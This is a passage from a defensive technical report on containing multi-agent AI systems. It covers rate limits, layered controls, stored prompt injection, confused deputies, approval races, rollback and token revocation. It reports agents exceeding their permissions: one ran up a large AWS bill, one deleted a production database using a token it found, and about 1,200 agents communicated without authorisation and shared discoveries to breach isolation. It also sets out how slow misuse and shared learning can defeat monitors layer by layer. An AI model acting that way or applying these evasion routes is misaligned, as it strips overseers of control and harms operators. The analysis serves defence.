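Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from public reports about 21 software projects between 2023 and April 2026. The full collection also includes related design gaps and feature requests, for a total of 110 entries. Khan attributes 27 of these entries to retry loops and 11 to agents that passed work to several others, though a second rater agreed only moderately with how the causes were classified. In one case, a user of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code spent $235 in four days. Because Khan searched specifically for overruns, the collection shows that the problem recurs across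 projects but not how common it is.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a more expensive case from May 2026, based on an account by the network engineer Lan Tian. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist network. The agent chose five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus other equipment, and repeatedly set it all up again. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network's community estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough. A limit on requests would have done little, because a few calls can create many expensive machines, so the operator needed a limit on the size and number of servers.

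Small charges can also add up. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes how an agent in OpenAI's Codex app reviewed the same data over and over while he was travelling. His account bought more credit in steps of $5, sometimes more than 20 times a day, and he had never set a limit on the total, which came to just under $500. A monthly quota would have stopped this, but a cap on each purchase would not.

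A budget can run out even when nothing loops or fails. Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs* reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool. Shared services can run out of capacity this way too. The Thoughtworks engineers' agents committed so often that they overloaded the automatic builds.

A budget that runs out abruptly may stop useful work halfway. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for teams of coding agents, recommends warning the operator at 80 per cent of a limit, slowing the agent at 90 per cent and stopping it at 100. In one of its case studies, a runaway agent used about $15 worth of tokens before anyone noticed.

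### Buying time, and patient misuse

As a safety measure, a rate limit mainly gives people more time to detect a problem. In the bound B + rT, halving the time to detection helps as much as halving the refill rate. The DN42 operator could not have noticed quickly from the bill, because AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. InfoQ points out that AWS's activity log records the creation of a server within minutes. Fixer's bucket allows 2,450 calls if detection takes 20 minutes and 172,850 if it takes 24 hours.

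An agent can misuse a service slowly without ever reaching its rate limit. Fixer could make one harmful call a minute, or 43,200 in 30 days, while using less than 1 per cent of its permitted rate. The operator can't lower the limit to one call a minute because Fixer needs far more than that for its normal work.

A rough calculation shows how far the objection holds. Suppose a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of flagging each harmful call, independently of the others, and the operator needs 20 minutes to respond to a flag. On average, the first flag comes on the hundredth harmful call, whether the agent takes a minute or a month to reach it. In the 20 minutes after the flag, a fast agent can make up to 2,450 more calls, while a slow one makes 20. The rate limit therefore restricts how many calls the agent can make while the operator responds, but it doesn't improve the monitor's detection rate.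 An agent that knows what triggers a flag may never trigger one.

A quota for each task covers part of this gap. If a normal bug needs 100 lookups, the company could allow 500 per task and require approval for more, however slowly Fixer makes them. A short-lived sandbox also helps. If each session ends after an hour, a hijacked Fixer that makes one harmful call a minute can make only 60 per session. But if the injected instruction is still in the task table, Fixer may read it in the next session and start again with a fresh allowance.

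## Whether several layers protect more than one

Each of the company's four layers misses some failures. The usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can stop what another lets through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains this with the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up. The paper is about methods for making AI models safe, but the same reasoning applies to sandboxes and gateways.

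### The multiplication argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each layer stops some of the failures that reach it.
2. The layers fail independently, so a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely.
3. A failure has to get past all the layers in a single attempt.
4. Therefore, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each one.

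If layer i misses a failure with probability mᵢ, the chance that all n layers miss it is

P = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the layers' failure rates to get the chance that all of them fail, on the explicit condition that they fail independently. Three layers that each fail 1 time in 100 would then all fail 1 time in 1,000,000. Dung and Mai calculate that ten layers that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail once in 10 billion, far less often than a single layer that fails 1 time in 100. But if the ten layers always fail together, they still fail 1 time in 10, so nine of them add no protection.

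Even the modest premise that each layer stops something has to be checked for the particular failure in question. Dung and Mai's calculation is for redundant layers, each meant to be enough by itself, but the company's layers mostly do different jobs. When Reader copies a stranger's bad recommendation into the task table, the rate limiter is irrelevant, and the sandbox allows the write because Reader has permission to write rows. Both layers therefore have m = 1, and including them in the multiplication doesn't change the result. The package mirror and the tests may be the only controls that help against this failure.

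### Common causes

Suppose the operator uses one administrator's credential for the sandbox host, the gateway and the database. An agent that obtains it can open the egress rules, give itself new permissions and raise its own rate limit. If this happens 1 time in 1,000, and three layers otherwise fail independently 1 time in 100 each, the total is

P = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

With a shared credential, the chance that all three layers fail together is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the credential, so making every layer ten times as reliable would hardly reduce it, and neither would adding a fourth layer that accepts the same credential.

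Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. They often describe it with a beta factor, the probability that when one component fails, a common cause makes the others fail too. If each layer's failure rate of 1 in 100 already includes the stolen credential, the beta factor is 0.1 and the joint failure rate is about 0.1 × 0.01, which is again 1 in 1,000.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose 10 per cent of attacks are hard, and two layers each miss half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones. Both layers will miss a quarter of the hard attacks, or 2.5 per cent of all attacks, even though they fail independently on any given attack. Multiplying their overall miss rates, which are 5 per cent each, would give only 0.25 per cent.

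*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checks on agents' actions fail together. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, including 560 dangerous ones that should have been blocked. The five checks were a list of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. The patterns missed 13.4 per cent of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.4 per cent, close to the 1.3 per cent that both actually missed. For two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent, the same calculation gives 1.1 per cent, but both actually missed 5.2 per cent.

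Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Three judges from one company let 32 dangerous actions through. Adding a fourth judge from another company reduced this to 19, while adding the text patterns instead reduced it to 4. These counts treat a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, which is appropriate when no reviewer is available. If a reviewer catches every dangerous action referred to them, adding the fourth judge works almost as well as adding the patterns, with 5 dangerous actions getting through rather than 4.

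The results favour combining different kinds of check, but they don't show that patterns and judges are independent. Yang found no correlation between them, but the sample was too small to rule one out. The engineers had also developed or corrected the patterns using most of the test actions. On a separate set of actions from areas such as cloud services, the patterns missed 52.9 per cent. Nobody in the experiment tried to design actions to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matches none of them.

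Software written by agents has a similar problem. In a classic experiment, Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program didn't fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 versions written by five coding agents, which again found many shared failures. Another study in its review, covering 224 problems and twelve models, found that combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Neither of the two newer studies has passed peer review yet. If the company asked one model to write the gateway, the egress filter and the tests for both, it should expect some of the same mistakes in all three.

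### Attempts that build on one another

The figure of 1 in 1,000,000 also assumes that an agent starts again from nothing after each failed attempt. On average, it would then need 1,000,000 attempts to get past three layers at once. An agent that keeps what it has learned can work on one layer at a time. It needs an average of 100 attempts to find a way past the first layer, another 100 for the next and 100 for the last, or 300 in all. In symbols, the expected number of attempts falls from

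1 / (m₁ × m₂ × m₃) to 1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + 1/m₃

A combination lock shows the same effect. With three dials of 100 numbers each, it has a million settings. But if each dial clicks at the right number, a person can find the combination in at most 300 tries.

The figure of 300 illustrates the logic and doesn't measure any real system. It depends on several assumptions:

- each attempt on a layer has the same 1 in 100 chance, regardless of earlier attempts;
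- the agent can tell when it has got past a layer;
- a method that worked once keeps working;
- later attempts, including those by other agents, can use that method.

An operator can try to make some of these false. For example, if restarting the sandbox closes a gap, the next agent has to find another. But if the fresh sandbox has the same flaw, the next agent can still learn how to exploit it from a note that an earlier agent left where it can read it.

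OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work independently shared discoveries and picked up where others had left off. After the incident, OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent of one another, so that agents would have to get past all of them at once. Independence alone doesn't ensure this, because agents that can store their progress can work out how to get past the layers one at a time.

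### Many agents

An operator who runs many agents gives a rare failure many chances to occur. If the probability of a failure is p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one failure in N runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Independent runs | Chance of at least one failure, if p is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100 | 9.5 per cent |
| 1,200 | 70 per cent |
| 3,000 | 95 per cent |

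*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unauthorised communication in the Hugging Face incident. At a small company, Fixer would reach 1,200 sessions in about a year if it started a new session for each bug and handled three or four a day. To keep the chance of any failure in those sessions below 1 per cent, the layers together would have to fail less than once in about 120,000 sessions.

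As with injected instructions, runs that share a model are unlikely to be fully independent. In the extreme case, either all 1,200 runs fail or none does. The chance of any failure is then 1 in 1,000, the same as for a single run, but the operator would face 1,200 failures at once. The average number of failures is still 1.2, as it would be if the runs were independent. Correlation between runs therefore makes incidents rarer and larger, and an operator who has seen no failures for months has learned less than they would have from the same number of independent runs.

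Large numbers of agents are much more dangerous when they share what they learn. Suppose 1,200 agents each make one attempt per round against three layers that each fail 1 time in 100. If each agent has to pass all three layers alone in a single attempt, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.12 per cent per round. If they share what they find, about 12 agents get past the first layer in the first round and tell the rest how. The agents then almost certainly get past the second layer in the second round and the third in the third, because the chance that all 1,200 fail against a given layer in one round is only about 6 in a million.

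### Connecting secure systems

These calculations treat the layers as separate obstacles, but layers exchange data, and connecting two systems can remove a guarantee that each had alone.

The standard example concerns noninterference, which means that what one party does has no visible effect on another. Under Goguen and Meseguer's original definition, a system has this property if deleting the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs leaves the public outputs unchanged. This definition works only for deterministic systems, which always respond to the same inputs in the same way. For other systems, researchers use a related property called deducibility security, which requires that someone who sees only the public events can't rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

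McCullough showed that systems can each have this property but lose it when connected, a problem that *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988) addresses. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives an example with two systems, A and B. Each counts the secret messages it receives and sends, and can send secret messages of its own at any time. At some point A sends a public stop signal, and both systems publish whether their count up to then was odd or even.

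By itself, neither A nor B reveals anything about its secret inputs. If A publishes "odd", it may have received one secret message, or received none and sent one. Now the operator connects them, so that each sends its secret messages to the other and B receives A's stop signal. Every message between them adds one to both counts.

| Secret messages between A and B | Secret messages from outside | A publishes | B publishes |
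|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | odd | odd |
| 3 | One, to A | even | odd |

If the two answers differ, anyone who sees them knows that at least one secret message came from outside. Both systems still work as they did before. A's own messages used to hide how many it had received, but B now counts those messages too, so comparing the answers cancels them out. This leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues warn that someone can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

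McCullough's solution was a stricter property called restrictiveness, under which a secret input may not change anything that affects the system's later public behaviour. A public input must therefore have the same effect whether or not a secret input came immediately before it. System B fails because a secret message just before the stop signal changes the published answer. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes restrictiveness as composable, meaning that restrictive systems remain restrictive when connected. Brackin and colleagues prove the same for a version that covers systems with shared stored data, such as the company's task table. Separability, which requires secret and public activity to be completely independent, is also composable.

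For deterministic systems of the kind Goguen and Meseguer considered, noninterference and restrictiveness are the same property, so the original definition does compose. It may not compose for systems whose behaviour can vary, such as agents. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connection if there is no feedback, and they gave a method that preserves it with feedback. The example has feedback because A and B send messages both ways, and the company has it because Fixer returns results to Reader.

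These theorems can't certify the company's whole system, because its agents are meant to influence one another. They are useful for narrower questions, such as whether Reader, which deals with strangers, can find out that Fixer is working on an unpublished security fix. Even if neither the table nor the message service reveals this to Reader on its own, the operator still has to check whether the two together do.

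Permissions can combine in a similar way. Suppose Fixer can read the unpublished fix but can't contact anyone outside, while Reader can reply publicly to bug reports but can't read the fix. Neither can publish the fix alone, but together they can if Fixer can send Reader text. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves more generally that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera also works for a company that has applied for a patent on the method. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, likewise conclude that agents proven safe alone can behave unsafely as a group.

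*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how common this is among skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. The study examined pairs of skills that were each safe alone. A scanner flagged many pairs as risky, and an audit found that about one in five of the flagged cases was a real risk. The rest were false alarms, so scanning combinations creates a lot of work for reviewers. The researchers estimate that one public registry contains about 14,000 real cases, all of which a scan of individual skills would miss.

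### Why layers can still help

Three layers can still protect more than one, even though these objections rule out the figure of 1 in 1,000,000. In Yang's test, even two closely related judges missed fewer actions together than either did alone. Both studies in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* found that diversity improved reliability, though by less than it would have if failures were independent. Layers are most useful when they fail for different reasons, as a text pattern and a model's judgement do.

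One layer can also detect what another failed to prevent. In the Hugging Face incident, isolation had already failed when a security alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to the agents. The alert stopped further activity, but it came on 19 July, more than a week after the agents started using Hugging Face credentials, which was too late to prevent the break-in.

Earlier detection would restore some of the benefit of multiplication, even against agents that share everything they learn. Suppose each attempt on a layer has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 1 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, and otherwise has no effect. Suppose also that the operator stops all the agents at the first alarm. Success and an alarm are then equally likely to come first, so the agents have a 1 in 2 chance of getting past each layer. Their chance of getting past all three is

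½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

If an attempt is ten times as likely to set off an alarm as to succeed, the agents have a 1 in 11 chance of getting through each layer before an alarm goes off, and a 1 in 1,331 chance of getting through all three. Each extra layer forces the agents to make more attempts, any of which can set off an alarm. The calculation fails if the agents can switch off the alarm, if they know which attempts don't trigger it, or if nobody responds to it.

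### Separate credentials, code and administrators

Layers that share a cause of failure can fail together, which suggests that no credential should be able to change more than one layer. The account that sets the egress rules shouldn't also be able to edit database permissions, and no agent should be able to read either credential. If the operator keeps every layer's configuration in one repository, permission to change that repository is as dangerous as a shared password. So is access to a backup that contains all the passwords.

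Code is a harder problem for the company, because its gateway enforces the rules for the task table, the message service and the API. On a diagram these are three layers, but one flaw in the gateway could disable all of them. The operator can add checks that don't depend on it:

- the database can apply its own row-level rules to each agent's account;
- Releaser can check the signature on a message instead of trusting that the gateway did;
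- the sandbox host can block unapproved destinations with its own filter;
- the API provider already enforces the limit of 600 calls a minute with its own software and staff.

The provider's limit doesn't replace the gateway's limits for each agent, but it keeps a faulty gateway from allowing unlimited use.

An administrator who manages every layer can also be a common cause of failure, because they may repeat the same misunderstanding in each. Anyone who steals that person's login or talks them into a change gets access to every layer. A larger company can assign the sandbox and the gateway to different people. A company with only one or two engineers can require a second person to approve any change that weakens a layer, though this protects less if both people know equally little about the system.

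Separate layers take more work to run. The company has more credentials to replace and more software to update, and an engineer may need two colleagues to fix an urgent fault. A different but weak layer may not be worth this effort. Yang tried a list of 50 text patterns that missed 85.7 per cent of the dangerous actions and caught only two or three that a group of three judges had missed. Improving a layer can also be wasted effort. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the main pattern list's misses by 20 per cent, but a group of three judges already stopped every additional action it caught.

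The operator therefore has to test the layers together, using the same attacks on each, and count the attacks that get past all of them. Such a test can reveal a shared cause of failure that nobody noticed in the design, but it can't confirm a very small failure rate. If 3,000 independent tests produce no joint failure, the operator can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 for attacks of that kind. Being equally confident that it is below 1 in 1,000,000 would take about three million tests without a joint failure.

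## Failures that occur when every layer works as specified

Testing the layers together reveals attacks that get past all of them, but it may miss failures that occur when every layer works as specified. A company can still publish something it shouldn't when the database accepts a write from an agent with permission to make it, the message service delivers an authentic message, and the rate limiter delays a call as its settings require. Each layer bases its decision on a few facts, such as who is making a call or how many calls they have made this minute. Failures occur when the right decision depends on a fact that only another layer has, or when a fact changes after a layer checks it.

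### Borrowed authority

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory because it stored usage statistics there. A user without that permission ran the compiler and named the billing file in the same directory as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, which overwrote the company's billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It held authority from two parties and could not determine whose authority a particular write should depend on.

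Releaser can become a confused deputy too. Suppose it reads each finished row before a release to write the release notes. The bug report behind row 41 contains an instruction for whoever prepares the release to describe all other open bugs. Reader copies the instruction into its summary, Fixer corrects the date bug and marks the row done, and Releaser later follows the instruction. It looks up row 58, which describes an unfixed security flaw, and publishes the description in the notes.

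The message service stops Reader from writing to Releaser, but the sentence reached Releaser through the shared database. The stranger couldn't read row 58 or publish anything, but Releaser could do both, and every check compared Releaser's actions with Releaser's own permissions. This is a stored injection, in which an attacker's text stays in a shared store until an agent with more authority reads it, perhaps days later.

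In 2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated a stored injection using tools from Supabase, a database provider. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes how an agent in Cursor reached a database through an MCP server. The researchers put instructions in a text field. When a developer used the agent to read such fields, the instructions directed it to fetch private data and write it back where the attacker could see it. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) gives support tickets as the example and explains that the agent's database role bypassed all row-level rules.

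Supabase objects that MCP doesn't bypass those rules, but agrees that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. The two descriptions are compatible because the database applied its rules, which exempted the account the agent used. Supabase also points out that no customer had reported such a leak by September 2025, so the case is evidence that the attack can work, but not that it was common.

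Supabase had already tried to prevent such attacks by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow any commands in them, which reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. A read-only mode stops an agent from changing the database, but Supabase still considers injection the main concern in that mode because the agent can read private data and expose it elsewhere. It advises connecting agents only to development databases or anonymised data. That suits a developer building a prototype, but the company's agents exist to process the live task table.

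A more general remedy is to make each request carry the permission it relies on. If Hardy's compiler requires a writable reference to the output file, not just its name, a user who can't write to the billing file can't supply that reference. For the release notes, the company could start a separate session with a credential that gives access only to row 41 and doesn't allow publishing. A conventional program would then attach the notes to the release.

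An injected sentence could still make those notes wrong, but it couldn't bring in row 58. The company has to issue a credential for every release, though, and the notes can't mention a related bug unless the operator adds its row. SEAgent, a system in Rashidi's survey, treats privilege escalation between agents as a confused-deputy problem. It instead tracks interactions between agents and tools in a graph and applies access rules to those interactions.

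### Checks that go out of date

At 10:00 the operator reviews Fixer's change for row 41 and approves its release. At 10:05 Fixer adds another commit to the same branch, which it has permission to do. At 10:10 Releaser finds a valid approval on row 41 and publishes the branch, including the unreviewed commit. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. It can happen by accident, but a hijacked Fixer could also deliberately wait for the approval before adding a commit.

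The company can prevent it by tying the approval to exact content. A hash function turns a file's contents into a short string, and any change to the contents almost certainly gives a different string. Git already identifies every commit by a hash, so the operator can approve a particular commit instead of "the fix for row 41". For a database row, the operator can approve a particular version number.

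A program outside Releaser's control then has to check the hash just before it publishes. It should fetch the code once, then hash that copy and build from it. If it checks the branch and then fetches the code again, Fixer can still change the branch in between, although Fixer has less time to do so.

A commit hash doesn't cover the packages from the mirror or the build script that the build also uses, and either could change while the commit stays the same. The operator can include hashes of both in the approval, or approve the finished package file instead of the source code. Some checks also depend on facts outside the hashed content. If the vulnerability lookup finds nothing at 10:00 and someone announces a flaw in one of the packages at 10:08, every hash still matches. The program has to repeat the lookup at release time, or the approval has to expire.

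The main drawback is repeated review. Correcting a typo cancels the approval, and an operator who has to approve almost the same change four times may stop reading it carefully. Freezing the branch when Fixer asks for a review avoids this, but then Fixer has to wait for the operator before it can make corrections.

Rashidi traces several problems that researchers usually study separately to one cause, which is authorisation "checked once and trusted forever". Two of the 39 papers in the survey deal directly with races of this kind. One introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks, and combined three defences:

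- rewriting the prompt;
- monitoring whether the relevant data has changed;
- fusing tools, so that a check and the action that depends on it run as one step.

Together, these reduced the rate of such flaws in the agents' runs from 12 to 8 per cent. The other paper found that the race was common in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after an agent plans an action but before it acts.

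Rashidi also finds that this research and work on MCP don't cite each other, though they study problems with the same structure. An MCP client may check a tool's description when it first discovers the tool, then trust the tool in every later call. Checking again immediately before use could help with both problems. An operator could also tie a tool's approval to a hash of its description, though the program behind the description could still change without affecting the hash.

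### Expired locks

Lock services often make locks expire, because otherwise an agent that crashed while holding one could block everyone else indefinitely. Suppose Fixer and Releaser share a file that lists the package versions for the build, and each must take a 30-second lock before changing it. Fixer takes the lock, reads the file and calls the vulnerability lookup. The account has reached its rate limit, so the gateway makes the call wait 45 seconds.

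| Time | Event | Highest lock number recorded by the store |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Fixer takes the lock, with number 33, and reads the file | 33 |
| 1 s | Fixer calls the lookup and starts waiting | 33 |
| 30 s | Fixer's lock expires | 33 |
| 31 s | Releaser takes the lock, with number 34, and reads the file | 34 |
| 40 s | Releaser removes a vulnerable package from the list | 34 |
| 46 s | Fixer gets its answer and tries to write the file with number 33 | 34 |

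Without the lock numbers, the store would accept Fixer's write, because Fixer has permission to change the file. Fixer's copy of the list is 46 seconds old, so the write would put the vulnerable package back. The lock service and the rate limiter both worked as specified, but neither had information about the other.

To prevent the late write, the lock service gives each new holder a number, called a fencing token, that is higher than the previous holder's. The agent's harness sends this token with every request to the store, which records the highest token it has received and rejects any request with a lower one. Fixer doesn't have to notice that its lock has expired, because the store checks the token.

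The harness has to send the number with reads as well as writes. If it sent the number only with writes, and Releaser didn't write until 50 seconds, the store wouldn't have received number 34 by 46 seconds and would accept Fixer's write. Releaser would then overwrite that change with a list based on what it had read at 31 seconds.

A version check on the file would also catch Fixer's late write. Fencing tokens are more useful when one lock covers several things, such as the file and a row in the same database. If Releaser had changed the file but not yet the row, a version check would reject Fixer's change to the file but accept its change to the row.

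Fencing tokens work only if the store supports them, and an outside API may not. Fixer also loses its work and has to start again. A two-minute lock would make the failure less likely, but a crashed agent could then block the file for two minutes, and a rate-limit wait of more than two minutes would still cause the failure. The easiest change is for Fixer to call the lookup before it takes the lock. The answer may then be out of date by the time Fixer writes, so the operator has to decide how old an answer is acceptable.

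*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem: agents hold a lock during each call but not while they plan the next one. Its experiment forced four agents to make conflicting changes to the same customer orders. Locks on individual calls let through an average of 4.91 conflicts per run, almost as many as the 4.97 without locks. Locking an order for an agent's whole task prevented the conflicts but made agents wait an average of 112 milliseconds when a short pause stood in for the model's planning. The waits grew with real calls to a small model, which took about 700 milliseconds each.

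### Partial undo

Suppose the operator discovers at noon that an injected instruction took over Fixer at 11:30, and restores Fixer's sandbox to its state at 11:25. Fixer's files and memory are clean again. But row 41 is still marked "done", and Releaser still has Fixer's message and may already have published the change. The restored Fixer has no memory of the last 35 minutes, so it may repeat some of its actions from that time.

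Restoring the sandbox itself can be fast. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that returns to an earlier state in an average of 1.86 milliseconds. It restores the agent's files and its running process together, because otherwise the process could refer to files that no longer exist. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the layer of files the agent has been changing, adds an empty layer on top, and keeps a frozen copy of the process. To go back, it switches to the earlier layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

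This works well because little changes between steps. The average step in the researchers' tests changed about 12 per cent of the process's memory and 0.005 per cent of the file data. Making a checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, and happens while the agent is waiting for its model. Two existing sandboxes took 425 and 644 milliseconds to restore an earlier state on the same kind of work. When agents searched for a code repair by trying many alternatives, DeltaBox cut the share of time they spent saving and restoring state from 39–51 per cent to 1–2 per cent.

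DeltaBox doesn't restore files outside the task's code repository or undo anything outside the sandbox. Dong and colleagues point out that an agent can repeat a package download after a rollback, but that undoing a database write needs support from the database.

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested a simpler method that copies the working directory before each risky command and restores it if the command fails. It worked in all 20 attempts, but a method that fails 14 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5 per cent, but the reported timings, 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it, imply about 39 per cent. The method doesn't undo a command that does the wrong thing without reporting an error and, like DeltaBox, it can't take back a request that the agent has already sent.

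#### Repeating, reversing and holding back

If the operator restores Releaser to a state from before it published version 2.4, Releaser may try to publish it again. An idempotency key lets a service recognise a repeated request, but only if both requests carry the same key, and the rollback erases any random key Releaser chose. The gateway should therefore build the key from values that the rollback doesn't change, such as the row number and the version.

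A compensating action is a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one, such as cancelling a booking or shutting down a server. The operator can set row 41 back to "claimed" and send Releaser a message that withdraws the first one. If actions depend on one another, they have to be reversed in the opposite order. Each kind of action needs its own reversal, and some, such as publishing the library, can't be reversed.

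With staged writes, the gateway holds an action back until a program has checked it, as GitHub's buffer does. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a whole task. It makes local changes in a shadow copy and puts messages and other outside actions in an outbox. When the task ends, it checks the whole sequence and either releases the results or discards them. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains an API key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal by itself, but the sequence could reveal the key.

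Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky tasks of this kind. Without protection, all 45 led to a forbidden action. Cordon stopped all of them, while the researchers' own versions of existing defences stopped 14. Because the researchers built those versions themselves, the comparison is better evidence for the benefit of checking a whole sequence than for how the products rank.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared staging with compensation and rollback. They had agents prepare messages in tasks that then failed, for example because a tool broke or the data went out of date, so no messages should have been sent.

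| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the steps | 200 |
| Atomix, which holds messages until the task is final | 0 |
| Atomix with messages misclassified | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid messages in a parallel test. Two methods other than Atomix also held messages back and sent no invalid ones, so the benefit comes from holding messages. The last row shows how much the result depends on the operator correctly telling the system which actions are irreversible.

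Checkpoints are still useful for ordinary faults. When the researchers made 30 per cent of tool calls fail in a customer-service benchmark, agents that restored checkpoints completed 53 per cent of their tasks cleanly, compared with 57 per cent for Atomix. With only 30 tasks each, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Agents using the other methods completed between 0 and 7 per cent cleanly.

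Staging makes agents slower and sometimes less useful. An agent that sends an email through Atomix learns only that the email is queued, so it can't wait for a reply within the same task. If a task has two irreversible actions, an outside service may accept the first and reject the second, and no system on the agent's side can guarantee that both succeed or neither does. An action that bypasses the gateway isn't staged.

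#### A production database in April 2026

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, hosted its database on Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane wrote that an agent deleted the production database and the backups on the same storage system. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the deletion took nine seconds and quoted a post in which Crane dated it to the afternoon of 24 April.

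Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it to call Railway's API. The API accepted the token and deleted the data immediately, as it would have for any automated script. Someone who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

The API worked as Railway had documented. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's deletion on 13 April, an employee explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent. The recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

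Railway initially indicated that it couldn't recover PocketOS's data, but by 27 April it had recovered it, apparently in full, according to a follow-up from Tom's Hardware (2026). Reports that the data was permanently lost are out of date. Railway also changed its API so that all deletions now have the 48-hour window.

The window uses extra storage and delays deletions that customers want. It also helps only if someone notices the mistake within two days, and it does not address why an agent could reach a token that allowed the deletion. For the company's own services, the operator should check whether every route to a dangerous action has the same safeguards, because an agent will often use the API where a person would use a website.

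### Late revocation

Suppose the operator discovers at 14:00 that an outsider has hijacked Fixer, and stops its sandbox at once. A message that Fixer sent at 13:58 is still in Releaser's queue, and at 14:05 Releaser reads it and publishes the change specified in the message. The message is authentic, and Fixer had permission to send it at the time.

Fixer's token may also still work after Fixer has stopped. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If Fixer gave the token to a sub-agent or left it in a log, anyone with that copy can use it until it expires. Under Fixer's rate limit, a token with an hour left allows up to 7,250 calls. A five-minute token allows at most 650, but agents have to renew it twelve times as often, and they soon stop working if the issuer goes down.

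The same problem can arise when nobody has stopped the agent, because a permission for one subtask can remain valid after the agent finishes that subtask. PORTICO, another system in Rashidi's survey, addresses this problem, which its developer calls lingering authority. It issues tokens with a time limit and withdraws them as soon as the agent completes the subtask.

To withdraw all of a Fixer session's tokens, messages and queued jobs at once, the company can have the gateway label them with a number assigned to that session. Sub-agents inherit the number. To stop a session, the operator first tells the gateway to reject its number and then shuts down the sandbox. The gateway has to check the number both when it accepts a message and when it delivers one. Cordon similarly compares staged actions with the agent's authority at the time of release.

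Every call and delivery then depends on an up-to-date list of stopped sessions. If the gateway can't reach the list, it must either stop all work or risk accepting a request from a stopped agent. The operator also loses legitimate work, since it may be unclear when the hijacking began and someone has to review everything the session sent. If Releaser has already read a message, cancelling the message doesn't help. The operator has to stop Releaser too, or restore it to a state from before it read the message.

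### Where a failure begins

A failure often becomes visible far from where it started. Jing and colleagues address this by dividing an agent system at five boundaries:

- between the user and the agent;
- between the agent and its tools;
- between the agent's decisions and their execution;
- between one agent and another;
- between the whole system and its environment.

Each connection has a contract that sets out the trust, authority, capabilities and stored state that may pass through it. Jing and colleagues count it as a violation when data crossing a boundary gains more of these than the contract allows. They assign the failure to the earliest boundary where this happened and treat everything later as propagation.

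By this rule, the leak in the release notes began at the boundary with the environment, when a stranger's sentence entered the system and became part of a task. An investigator who looked only at Releaser might restrict its access to row 58, but Reader could still pass the next such sentence to Fixer.

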